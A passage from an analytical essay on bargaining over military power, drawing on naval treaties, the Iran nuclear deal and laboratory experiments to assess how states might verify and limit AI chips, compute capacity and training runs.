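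States can soften the trade-off, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1987 treaty that abolished their intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The later design gave inspectors access to a single production facility, where a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Both governments knew that some violations might go unnoticed, but they judged the chance of detection still high enough.

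According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the cases, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. They chose the cases for variety, so the cases can't show how often the trade-off decides the outcome. The documents do show that officials in very different governments worried about the trade-off, sometimes in almost the same words as the theory.

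### Why AI may be harder to inspect than uranium

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches people at most economically valuable work. Many technologies are dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. Vaynman and Volpe have compared the major weapon technologies of the last 150 years on two features. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, because inspectors need more access when this is difficult. The second is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, because access to a technology that is used everywhere reveals more.

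Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is narrowly used. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about tanks or aircraft. States could therefore accept inspection. On one analysis, AI's civilian and military uses are also hard to tell apart, but AI is used everywhere, which puts it in an arms control "dead zone". The program that routes delivery drones could, with small changes, direct a swarm of armed ones. To check how the program was being used, an inspector would have to see algorithms, training data and plans for the system, all of which a rival could exploit. On this analysis, an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants would not work for the most general AI models.

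They propose an "AI cartel" instead, in which the leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable. Military systems might carry a digital mark or run on distinct hardware, and members would sell military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. Companies would join to keep government customers. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention for a similar reason, partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

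Such a cartel would do little about delay, because it would label AI systems without limiting how many a state could build, so a rising state could obey every rule and still grow. Vaynman and Volpe also admit that the cartel could work only if cheating brought no more than a short and modest advantage. If the first country to reach AGI could use it to eliminate its adversaries, they expect the temptation to cheat to be too strong for any agreement. This matches the threshold in the detection game, which rises with the size of the shift.

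Their pessimism applies more to limits on what AI does than to limits on how much compute a state has. An inspector can't see from outside whether a model plans deliveries or air raids, but a hall containing 100,000 chips is large and uses a lot of electricity. Their claim that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on specialised factories is true of models and algorithms, which spread easily, but not of chips. A single Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in American data centres. A government could therefore learn roughly how many chips exist without reading anyone's code, though it would need much closer access to learn what they are doing.

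### Counting chips and checking training runs

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out how states could do both. They consider rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and draw on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. They divide the problem into four tasks:

- Confirm that a declared model really came from the training run its developer describes.
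- Confirm that the declared model, data and code have the properties the agreement requires.
- Account for everything that known data centres do, so that no run goes undeclared.
- Establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

A simple ceiling on the number of chips mainly requires the last task and a count of the chips at known sites. A ceiling on the size of training runs also requires the first and third tasks, because someone could use a legal data centre for an illegal run.

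To check a declared run, the developer could keep records of what its chips did, and a separate set of computers that both sides trust could repeat part of the work to see whether the results match. This would show that the declared run took place, but not that it was the only one. To detect other runs, power meters or similar instruments could estimate how much work the data centre did in total, and the declared runs should add up to that amount. Other devices could intercept the data passing between chips and check it for anything that doesn't fit the declaration. The chips could also keep a secure log of their activity.

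The remaining three methods rely on people. Staff could report violations confidentially, inspectors could interview staff, and intelligence agencies could continue their existing work. Baker and colleagues describe all six methods as largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement alone.

Independent detection methods are valuable because of the trade-off. Suppose each method has at most a 25% chance of revealing a violation in a given period, well short of the 49% needed in the earlier example. Three independent methods together could have a 58% chance. Several weak methods, each limited to a narrow kind of information, might give enough assurance without opening any laboratory completely. The benefit shrinks if the methods tend to fail together, for example because a single disloyal supplier built two of them.

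### What is ready, and what it would give away

None of the technical methods was ready for use between rivals when Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025. They outlined a plausible answer to every difficulty they found, but expected that a determined state could get around the technical layers until much more research was done. The methods that rely on people needed the least preparation. In the table, the first two columns follow their assessment, and the last applies Coe and Vaynman's reasoning to that assessment.

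| Method | State in mid-2025 | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | In use | Nothing that the inspected state agrees to hand over |
| Whistleblower programmes | Possible with little preparation, but effectiveness unclear | Whatever staff choose to report, including unrelated secrets |
| Interviews with staff | Possible with little preparation, but effectiveness unclear | Who works on what, and possibly more |
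| Power meters and repeated runs | Analysis and trusted computers still to be developed | How busy a site is, and code or data if the trusted computers leak |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Some could be added to existing chips, but the strongest need new hardware | Potentially the model and the method of training it |
| Security features inside chips | Simple versions common, but not secure enough against a state | The most detailed view of what the chips do |

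The inspection methods that would reveal most about a violation could also reveal most about everything else. Engineers are trying to detect violations without exposing other information, much as the missile sensor of 1987 did. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes adding two components to each AI chip. A "guarantee processor" would check the chip's activity against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect the chip and the processor from tampering. The processor could then confirm that a run stayed below a limit without revealing how the developer had trained the model. Its designs would be open for anyone to examine, since there may be no organisation that every government would trust with such a detailed view of its AI work.

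So far this exists only as a design. The paper compares options ranging from software changes, which would be quicker to introduce, to custom hardware, which would be more secure. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned the overview in the same series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

A device of this sort takes the place of a neutral inspector, and states may doubt its neutrality in the same way. Coe and Vaynman note that a third party could in principle avoid the trade-off altogether by reporting only whether a state was complying. The UN inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be such a party, but the CIA infiltrated their teams. A government would have similar fears about a processor designed by its rival or made by a company under its rival's influence. Publishing the design helps only if someone can also check that the finished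 chip matches it, and Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) treats international trust in the devices as a separate requirement that engineering alone can't meet.

The danger is greater if the device can also enforce the rules, because a processor that can stop an illegal training run might also be able to stop a legal one. If one government controlled the device, it could use it to disable its rival's data centres in a crisis. In the model, this would raise the value of conflict to the watching state much more than seeing some of its rival's code would. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

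Inspection would also make sabotage easier, because the inspected state would hand over a list of targets. The added risk is small where satellites already show the buildings, but larger where inspection reveals details of power supplies, security or the progress of a particular model.

The two leading countries would give up different amounts of secrecy by accepting the same inspection rules. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be less risky for a state where private firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them. That description fits American data centres better than Chinese ones, so China would probably reveal more. During the Cold War, the more open United States tended to ask for inspections, which the Soviet Union tended to refuse. But American companies have more to lose from the theft of their models, and inspectors might find more military secrets in American data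 centres as the armed forces use them more.

### Chips that nobody has declared

Instruments attached to known chips cannot detect chips in an unknown building. Governments would have to find those through intelligence agencies and informants, helped by sales records from the few companies that make the chips. These records would work best for chips sold after an agreement began. For older chips, governments would have to reconstruct where several years' worth of hardware had gone.

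A freeze makes old errors in the chip count matter for longer. Suppose a country declares a million chips and has another 100,000 that nobody can trace. If its declared stock kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, the missing chips would be equivalent to about 1% of it after two years. Under a freeze, they would still be equivalent to 10%, less any that had worn out.

How much a hidden data centre matters depends on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs add little to a hundred but would greatly strengthen a state that is supposed to have none. A hidden data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold about 0.6% of the world's 17.1 million. If both countries were allowed large stocks, hiding one would change the balance only slightly, and a modest chance of detection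 might be enough to deter it. Under a ban on large training runs, the same data centre could produce the only model of its kind, so inspectors would have to be nearly certain of finding it.

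## Evidence from naval treaties, nuclear deals and experiments

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five governments agreed to limit their battleships, a power-generating asset that states could see, count and destroy. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so these governments had little need for inspectors.

### The Washington treaty

After the First World War, Britain still had the largest fleet, but the United States was the rising naval power. According to a U.S. Navy history, a programme that President Wilson proposed in 1919 would have added more than 50 first-line vessels and made the American fleet larger than the British one. Japan was also expanding its navy, and its parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers.

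The American "stop now" proposal for the conference would halt battle-fleet construction roughly where each country stood, which a history from Kansas State University puts at about half the level the American navy's planners had first requested. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped each navy's capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches.

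| | Capital-ship ceiling (tons) | Share of American ceiling | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Carrier ceiling (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 18 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 22 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 10 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 10 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 10 | 60,000 |

The ceilings applied to replacements, so the fleets would reach these ratios only as old ships retired. Britain at first kept 580,450 tons to America's 500,650. Apart from a few listed exceptions, nobody could start a new capital ship until November 1931, and none could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches.

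Each navy had six months to make its surplus ships useless for war and eighteen to finish scrapping them, usually by sinking them or breaking them up. By Chadefaux's count, the United States gave up 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The United States was the rising state, so it was destroying ships that would have made it stronger, as his argument requires.

In return, the United States got an end to the alliance between Britain and Japan, which had worried Washington. Otherwise, the Americans relied more on threatening to keep building ships than on offering concessions. As a candidate and in his first months in office, President Harding had backed finishing Wilson's ships, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, reports that Harding planned to talk sweetly at first and, if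 the others balked, to tell them "it's a race".

Harding might have struggled to get the fleet built. Senator William Borah was trying to stop construction by cutting the navy's funding, and both houses of Congress had passed a resolution calling for a conference. The United States was therefore giving up a fleet that it might never have paid for. A rising state will settle for less in return for a compute limit if its gain from racing is uncertain, and the same reasoning may explain why the United States asked for so little.

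### What Japan got for accepting less

Japan was offered 60% of the American tonnage. Its naval strategists doubted that this was enough to win a war in the Pacific, and many wanted 70%. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of Japan's delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, still saw an advantage in the cuts because they would also shrink the American fleet.

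Katō also asked for a second asset. Under Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to build no new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The freeze covered Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii, and it left out Singapore, which lies west of the line that the treaty drew for British possessions. An American fleet crossing the ocean would have nowhere nearby to repair and refuel. If that cost it 15% of its fighting strength, a Japanese fleet with 60% of its tonnage would have about 70% of its strength on arrival. (The 15% is only an illustration.)

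Chadefaux's model has one kind of military resource, but here the states reached a deal by trading two kinds. Ships gave the United States power everywhere, but bases near Japan mattered mainly against Japan, so freezing the bases was a concession mainly to Japan. This reduces the problem Chadefaux found with third states.

American code-breakers were also reading Japanese telegrams, which confirmed press reports of what Japan would need before it accepted the ratio. That removed some of the private information that can cause negotiators to miss a deal.

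It is much less clear whether the treaty prevented a war. Chadefaux argues that Anglo-American tension was serious, and quotes a 1919 letter comparing relations between the two countries to those between Britain and Germany before 1914. But he also quotes a British official who insisted in 1927, four years after the treaty took effect, that war with America was "not unthinkable". Either the limit hadn't removed the danger, or officials were talking about a war that neither government seriously expected. The case is good evidence that states can bargain over power, but weaker evidence that these two would have fought without the treaty.

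### The race moves to cruisers

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have. Navies soon adopted the maximum as their standard design and began to compete in building these "treaty cruisers". According to Dingman's U.S. Naval Institute article, Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage in these years as the United States and Japan combined. Britain, which the battleship limit had protected from being overtaken, was thus building the most in the classes that remained open.

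The definitions left other gaps. A carrier under 10,000 tons didn't count as a carrier, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to weigh less than that. Italy went further, building cruisers well over the limit and misreporting their weight. Anyone outside a dockyard could count ships, but it was harder to tell whether a cruiser displaced 10,000 tons or 11,000.

A 1927 conference in Geneva tried to extend the limits and failed. The British wanted to keep about 70 cruisers, the Japanese wanted a better ratio than they had for battleships, and the Americans wanted the old ratio for everything. None of the heads of government tried hard to rescue the talks.

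The naval powers did better in London in 1930, after the stock-market crash made savings urgent. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. The three largest navies gave up nine more capital ships between them, though each could keep one of these as a partly disarmed training ship. The treaty also expanded the definition of aircraft carriers to include small ones and limited the size of submarines.

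The Peace Economy Project lists the treaty's cruiser limits as 339,000 tons for Britain, 323,500 for the United States and 208,850 for Japan. It adds that some of the treaty's limits were higher than the powers' existing tonnage, so a navy could grow without breaking the treaty.

Heavy cruisers, which carried eight-inch guns, were the hardest part to negotiate. The United States could have 18 and Japan 12, or 67% as many. To make this acceptable in Tokyo, the United States agreed not to finish its last ships until 1938. With this delay, Japan would have 72.2% of American strength in 1935 and less in each year after. The United States had only postponed its growth, and Japan's relative strength would peak shortly before both treaties expired at the end of 1936.

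### Why Japan left

The logic of shifting power suggests that Japan should have wanted to extend the treaty limits. The United States could easily outbuild it, and President Roosevelt had persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred new ships over eight years. A treaty that held the Americans to ten ships for every six or seven Japanese ones was better for Japan than an unrestricted arms race. But Japan demanded equal ceilings for the three largest navies, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. The other powers still refused equal ceilings, and Japan's delegates walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936.

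Dingman explains this mostly by Japan's domestic politics. A faction around Admiral Katō Kanji (no relation to the minister) had opposed the ratio since 1922. Prime Minister Hamaguchi overrode the faction in 1930 with the emperor's help, but he was wounded in an assassination attempt that year and later died of the wound. The faction then stripped the treaty's supporters of influence in the navy. This is the domestic commitment problem that Chadefaux describes, but the treaty also helped to organise its own opponents, because the ratio gave them a simple number to resent.

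The cost of racing had also changed. In the 1920s governments believed that cutting arms spending would make them richer. By the mid-1930s, spending on warships seemed to be reviving their economies, most quickly in Japan. States that agree to limit arms share the savings from not racing. Once a race looks profitable, there are no savings to share, so changing the ratio would not have solved the problem.

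The battleship limit held for about fourteen years. Historians credit the naval treaties with saving money and easing relations in the 1920s, but disagree about their longer-term effect. Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a history of the American navy in the Second World War, blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. Japanese historians writing after the war thought Japan had prospered under the limits and might have avoided war by keeping them.

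The two-year notice period gave the other governments a warning, but in 1936 American and British leaders were confident of winning an arms race and did little to save the treaty. A state that expects to win after a limit ends has little reason to make concessions to extend it.

### Coal and steel

The governments that founded the European Coal and Steel Community placed Germany's coal and steel under a common authority with France's instead of capping Germany's steel output. Chadefaux treats this as a bargain over the underlying sources of power, made by people who had seen interwar arms limits fail to stop Germany's rise.

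West Germany was the rising state, and France feared the consequences of its recovery. The Versailles treaty of 1919 had tried to keep Germany weak, which gave it strong reason to escape the treaty's terms. The Treaty of Paris, signed in 1951, let German industry grow inside a shared market. In return for joining, Germany gained trade and an end to the controls that the occupying powers had placed on the Ruhr, its main industrial region. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, said the plan behind the treaty would make war between the two countries "not only unthinkable but materially impossible".

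That was an exaggeration. The mines and mills stayed where they were, and the High Authority that supervised them could fine companies but couldn't physically enforce the treaty. Pooling made preparations for war easier to see, but it didn't lower Germany's odds in a war, since Germany would have kept its steelworks if it had broken the treaty. Chadefaux argues that any lasting departure from such precise rules would have shown hostile intent early, while France still had time to respond. In the detection game, this corresponds to a higher chance of discovery.

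A ceiling on a dual-use asset such as steel also reduces its considerable peacetime value. By pooling steel instead, the states lost none of that value and even gained some, since the Community was partly a trade zone and partly a cartel.

The Community's treaty expired in 2002 after its full fifty-year term, and the European Community took over its work. France and Germany haven't fought since the Community was founded, but we can't credit much of that peace to the Community alone. Allied troops were stationed in West Germany, Germany was divided, and France and West Germany soon had a common enemy and a common American ally. Because there were so many other reasons for peace, we can't infer from this one success whether pooling would reassure two rivals who have no ally in common.

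### Iran's uranium

Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement is closer to the relationship the theory describes, because the parties distrusted each other and one side had openly threatened to attack. Iran was the rising state, in that its enrichment programme was bringing it nearer to a weapon. Enrichment increases the concentration of the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations need about 4%, and weapons normally use about 90%.

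Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for fifteen years and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. For ten years it would enrich with about 5,000 of its roughly 19,000 installed centrifuges. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. In return, the six countries lifted sanctions on Iran's oil and banks. International inspectors monitored the sites.

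The deal left Iran with the means to start again, which looks like a weakness. A simple example shows why it can also be what holds such a deal together. (It is illustrative and leaves out the threat of force to begin with.) Suppose a state gets 0.3 of a prize each period without a weapon and would get 0.6 with one. The weapon costs 0.5 and takes one period to build, and the discount factor is 0.9. Building is worth

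0.3 − 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 5.2.

The same state would be equally well off with 0.52 in every period, so its rival can secure restraint by giving up 0.22 a period. The rival then keeps 0.48 each period, or 4.8 in all. If it stops conceding the 0.22, the first state builds, and the rival gets only 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4.3. The rival therefore has a reason to keep conceding for as long as the first state could still build. The difference of 0.5 between 4.8 and 4.3 is the cost of the weapon, which the two states save by agreeing.

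The rival may also be able to use force. If an attack would permanently hold the first state at 0.3, the rival would get 7, minus its losses from fighting. It would then do better by attacking than by keeping the deal if those losses were below 2.2. The threat of attack can reduce what the rival has to give in return for restraint, as in the "grand bargain" of Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel. But if the rival comes to believe that it would lose little by attacking, or that sanctions alone would be enough, it has less reason to give what it promised.

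In May 2018, President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal and restored the sanctions that the United States had lifted in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear program. Inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within those limits, but Trump objected, among other things, that they would expire. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed them in steps. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, and by June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms at that level, enough for several bombs if enriched further.

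Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers struck three nuclear sites nine days later. Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences the year before, which made an attack less risky. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, and nobody outside the country knew with confidence where its enriched uranium was. Britain, France and Germany brought back the United Nations sanctions that September.

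This sequence partly fits the theory. Nobody bombed the enrichment sites until the limits were no longer in force. But Debs and Monteiro's game predicts that a state won't build something its rival can see and is willing to attack, and Iran enriched uranium in front of inspectors for years. Iran may have doubted the threat, or wanted a stock of uranium to trade away in a new deal. If it wanted the uranium to trade, bargaining over an asset gave it a reason to acquire more of it first.

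The case also shows that trying to destroy an asset can leave the attacker knowing less about what remains. Inspectors knew the size of Iran's stock far better before the bombing than afterwards.

### The restraint that leaves no record

All these deals are famous because they followed a crisis or an arms race. Chadefaux thinks states more often restrain themselves quietly, which leaves no treaty or meeting for historians to find. One of his examples is Choiseul, an eighteenth-century French minister, who kept the navy he was rebuilding at about two-thirds the size of the British fleet to avoid provoking an attack.

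Counts of past wars may overstate how often power shifts lead to war, because they can leave out rivalries in which the rising state held back early and no open challenge followed. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) cites a tally by the political scientist Graham Allison, who found that 12 of 16 cases of a rising power challenging a ruling one ended in war, a rate of 75%. If there were three uncounted rivalries for each of those 16, the true rate would be 12 out of 64, or about 19%.

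But the same reasoning makes Chadefaux's theory hard to test, because almost any evidence fits it. If two states sign an arms treaty, they have bargained over power. If they stay at peace without one, they may have bargained silently. If they fight, one of the obstacles he lists must have been present, and researchers can nearly always point to a third state or a difficult domestic faction. The public record would look the same if the 48 quiet rivalries in the example were cases in which nobody was ever tempted to attack.

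Records of private decisions can separate these explanations. If Chadefaux is right, archives should contain many cases like Choiseul's, in which officials gave up a programme and recorded that they did so for fear of a rival's attack. Coe and Vaynman's documents on inspection are evidence of this kind for their own theory. Timing can also help, since a rising state should restrain itself more when its rival becomes able to strike and less when the rival is busy elsewhere. The clearest counterexample would be a war over a build-up that both sides could see and that the rising state could have cut with little loss, when no third state or domestic opponent stood in the way.

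The bias can also make treaties look more effective than they are. Governments find it easiest to sign arms limits when they don't much expect to fight each other, as was the case for Britain and the United States in 1922. Even if most treaties survived, that would be weak evidence of what a treaty could do for states that do expect to fight.

Some bargains over power kept the peace by harming a third party. In 1769 Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, whose leaders came close to war. Russia, Prussia and Austria settled the matter in 1772 by each taking a part of Poland, which had no say in the agreement. Chadefaux counts this as a success because the new land restored the balance between Austria and Russia.

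### War in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher chooses who faces a shift in power, which removes the selection problem. Abbink and colleagues had students at Nanjing Audit University play a version of the two-period model. In the main part, 230 participants in sessions of ten played 20 rounds, each with a new partner, and earned about $10 on average.

In each round, a rising and a declining player divided 10 tokens in a first stage and another 10 in a second. The rising player made the offers, and the declining player could accept or fight for all 20 tokens. Fighting took 5 tokens from each player. The declining player's chance of winning was 0.8 in the first stage but only 0.3 in the second. A fight in the second stage also cancelled the first division, unlike in the model described earlier.

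Fighting at once was worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could hand over at most 10 in the first stage and had no reason to give anything later, so the theory predicts war every time. A second version lowered the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage to 0.7, which reduced the value of war to 9 tokens and made peace possible. A third version kept the original odds but required the rising player to announce its second offer in advance, and the computer enforced that offer.

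Another 160 students played with the original odds and either chatted in writing for two minutes before each round or kept the same partner throughout. A final 80 played with a higher or lower cost of war.

| Version | War's value to the declining player | Prediction | First-stage wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | war | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift | 9 | peace | 41.0% |
| Binding second offer | 11 | peace | 44.3% |
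| Chat beforehand | 11 | war | 28.9% |
| Same partner throughout | 11 | war | 37.4% |
| War costs 9 each | 7 | peace | 26.8% |
| War costs 1 each | 15 | war | 71.8% |

The theory correctly predicts the direction of the first three results but not their size. Players often kept the peace when they should have fought, and they also went to war after being offered a better deal. When the rising player offered all 10 tokens at the start, the rate of war was 46.8% in the original game and 25.1% in the game with the smaller shift. In the game with an expensive war, the rate after the same offer was 7.8%.

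The rising players behaved much as the commitment problem implies. They gave generously in the first stage, but once they were stronger, they offered less than half a token on average in the original game. Declining players learned to ignore unenforced announcements about the second stage, and these announcements had no measurable effect on their choices.

Binding offers had limited benefits because the rising players often promised too little. To match the value of war, they had to promise at least 11 tokens over the two stages, and 42.2% of their offers fell short. War followed 59.8% of those low offers, compared with 31.8% of the adequate ones. The declining players earned 11.8 tokens, up from 10.2 in the original game, while the rising players earned no more than before.

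Chat reduced war more than binding offers did, even though nothing said in it was enforceable. Many pairs seem to have settled on an equal split, either 5 tokens in each stage or 10 in the first and none in the second. This is encouraging for diplomacy, but it may depend on there being an obvious fair division, which two governments that disagree about what they are owed do not have.

### A longer future makes war more likely

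In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested Fearon's version of the model, in which the game can continue indefinitely. The 72 subjects were again students. The rising player's chance of winning a war went from 0.3 in the first period to 0.7 afterwards, and a war cost each player 0.2. After each period, a computer determined at random whether the game continued. The chance of continuing, which serves as the discount factor, was 0.3 for half the subjects and 0.7 for the other half.

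Fearon's condition for war is d × p2 − p1 > c(1 − d)². With d = 0.7, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so the declining player should fight. With d = 0.3, the left side is negative, and the players should agree on a first offer of 0.73. A longer future makes war more likely here because it contains more periods in which the declining player would be weak.

Each group played the full set of pairings twice. The first time, the two groups rejected first offers about equally often (54% with the longer future and 55% with the shorter). The second time, the rates were 63% and 51%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The gap was larger for offers of 0.7 or more, which subjects with the longer future rejected 61% of the time and those with the shorter future 35% (p < 0.01). So the effect appeared mainly among experienced players and for offers where the theory predicts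 it.

This seems to conflict with Abbink and colleagues' finding that a lasting partnership reduces war, but their pairs began a new dispute in every round, even after a war, so a player could punish a partner or build a reputation. In Tingley's game, the first war settled who held the prize for the rest of the game. Repeated dealings can help rivals who will survive any one conflict, but when one conflict decides everything after it, a long future raises the stakes.

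### The trade that nobody has tested

In both experiments, the researchers fixed the odds of winning, and the subjects could bargain only over outcomes, by dividing tokens. The results support the account of why shifting power causes war, but they don't test Chadefaux's remedy, because no player could offer to become weaker. Tingley suggests that future experiments might let players bargain over the distribution of power. Abbink and colleagues suggest letting today's gains raise tomorrow's strength. They expect this to cause more war on balance, because a declining player who received a poor offer would have even more to fear.

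The missing option would be easy to add to their game. The rising player would propose both a division of the first 10 tokens and the odds for the second stage. If it left the odds at 0.8 in its rival's favour, the rival could count on 11 tokens over the two stages and the rising player on 9, whereas the rising player would lose 1 on average if they fought at once. Under the game's rules, the odds would have to stay fully frozen to keep the peace, because a war in the second stage reopens the first division. If the first division stood even after a war, the rising player could let its own odds climb from 0.2 to 0.4 and still keep the peace.

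Chadefaux's theorem predicts that war would disappear in such a game, but the results for binding offers suggest that it wouldn't, since those players also had a complete solution available and often offered too little. Giving up strength might be harder still if people see it as a loss rather than as part of an exchange. Or it might be easier, because a player can see that the odds have changed and doesn't have to trust anyone's plan. An experiment could also give the asset a value of its own or hide part of it from the other player, making it more like steel or uranium than battleships.

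The rates of war in these games can't be used to estimate the rate among states, because students playing for a few dollars face far lower stakes than governments that risk millions of lives. Comparisons between versions of the games are more useful. In the laboratory, a higher cost of fighting did more to prevent war than a smaller shift in power or an enforceable promise.

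## Limiting chips, computing capacity or training runs

The Washington treaty listed by name the ships each navy could keep. Governments bargaining over compute would first have to decide what to count. They could limit the supply of new AI chips, the total capacity each country holds, or the number of calculations in any one training run. Each choice would limit a different part of future power, and one version would make the country that is now behind the rising state.

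### New chips

A supply limit would apply where chips leave the factory or cross a border. Governments would decide how many advanced chips manufacturers could make each year, or how many each country could receive.

Most proposals use control of supply to back up some other rule. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a "Plan A" in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan relies on controlling the chip supply and tracking 98.5% of chips through audited sites. Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, would give countries access to the newest chips, chip-design tools and large cloud services only while they kept to agreed safety standards.

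A supply limit works slowly if it allows any output at all. The world's stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents had been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, so roughly 12 million of them were less than a year old. If factories kept making 12 million a year and none wore out, the stock would reach 29 million after one year and 41 million after two. Without a limit, growth at the earlier rate would bring it to 56 million and then 186 million. Even with output capped, the stock would more than double in two years, and countries would keep the chips they already own.

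### Everything a country holds

A ceiling on total capacity would cover old chips as well as new ones. It is the limit most like the tonnage ceilings of 1922 and most like fixing x in the power function p(x). It would restrict which models a country could train and how many copies it could run. It would also cost the most in peacetime, because the same chips serve paying customers.

The nearest precedent is a limit that one country tried to impose on others. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes an American export rule that capped how much compute could go to a middle tier of countries and required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their own compute in the United States.

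Negotiators would need a common unit for counting different chips. Epoch AI converts each chip into H100-equivalents using its maximum rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic, but warns that this is approximate because chips also differ in memory and software. A country at its limit could therefore buy chips with strengths the formula leaves out, much as navies under treaty limits built the largest cruisers allowed.

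Electricity is easier to meter than performance, but the choice of measure changes China's share of AI compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts that share at about 11% in gigawatts, using the same Epoch AI database that gives just over 5% by rated performance. If both figures describe the same chips, China's deliver less than half as much performance per watt as everyone else's. Equal ceilings in gigawatts would then leave China with less than half of America's computing power.

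Governments could also limit how chips are used. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies use no more than 15% of their compute for research that makes models more capable. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on this research and only 19% on serving customers. It could move the excess to customers and safety research, so it would give up much less income than if it had to switch the chips off. But a government that left such a deal could move all of that compute back within days, because the chips would still be there.

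### One training run

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty on this basis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Their treaty has two thresholds and a rule about hardware:

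- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Anyone who wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision. If each chip achieves half of that, the largest legal private cluster, with 16 H100s, would need about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in 90 days would take about 130 chips, a tiny fraction of the world's stock, so inspectors would have to find quite small hidden clusters.

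A limit on training holds down the quality of the best model but not the number of copies, so a country with five times the chips can run five times as many, or let each one work longer on a problem. Scher and colleagues note that some newer models improve with extra computation at the time of use, which makes a rule about training less effective. Their treaty lets countries keep their chips and run existing models on them, and they admit that a country could then break out quickly. If governments decommissioned the chips and the factories instead, they think rebuilding might take a decade or more.

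China might find a limit on training runs easier to accept than a limit on computing capacity. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy and are not pursuing human-level AI. Using AI that widely requires many chips but not necessarily the largest training runs.

### Who gains from each limit

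Suppose the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 15, which are their percentage shares of frontier compute in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026). Suppose also that without an agreement the American stock would triple each year and the Chinese stock would double. (The growth rates are only illustrative.)

| Agreement | American stock after two years | Chinese stock after two years | Chinese stock as a share of American |
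|---|---|---|---|
| None | 675 | 60 | 9% |
| 15 new units a year for each country | 105 | 45 | 43% |
| Total capacity frozen | 75 | 15 | 20% |
| Ceiling on each training run only | 675 | 60 | 9% |

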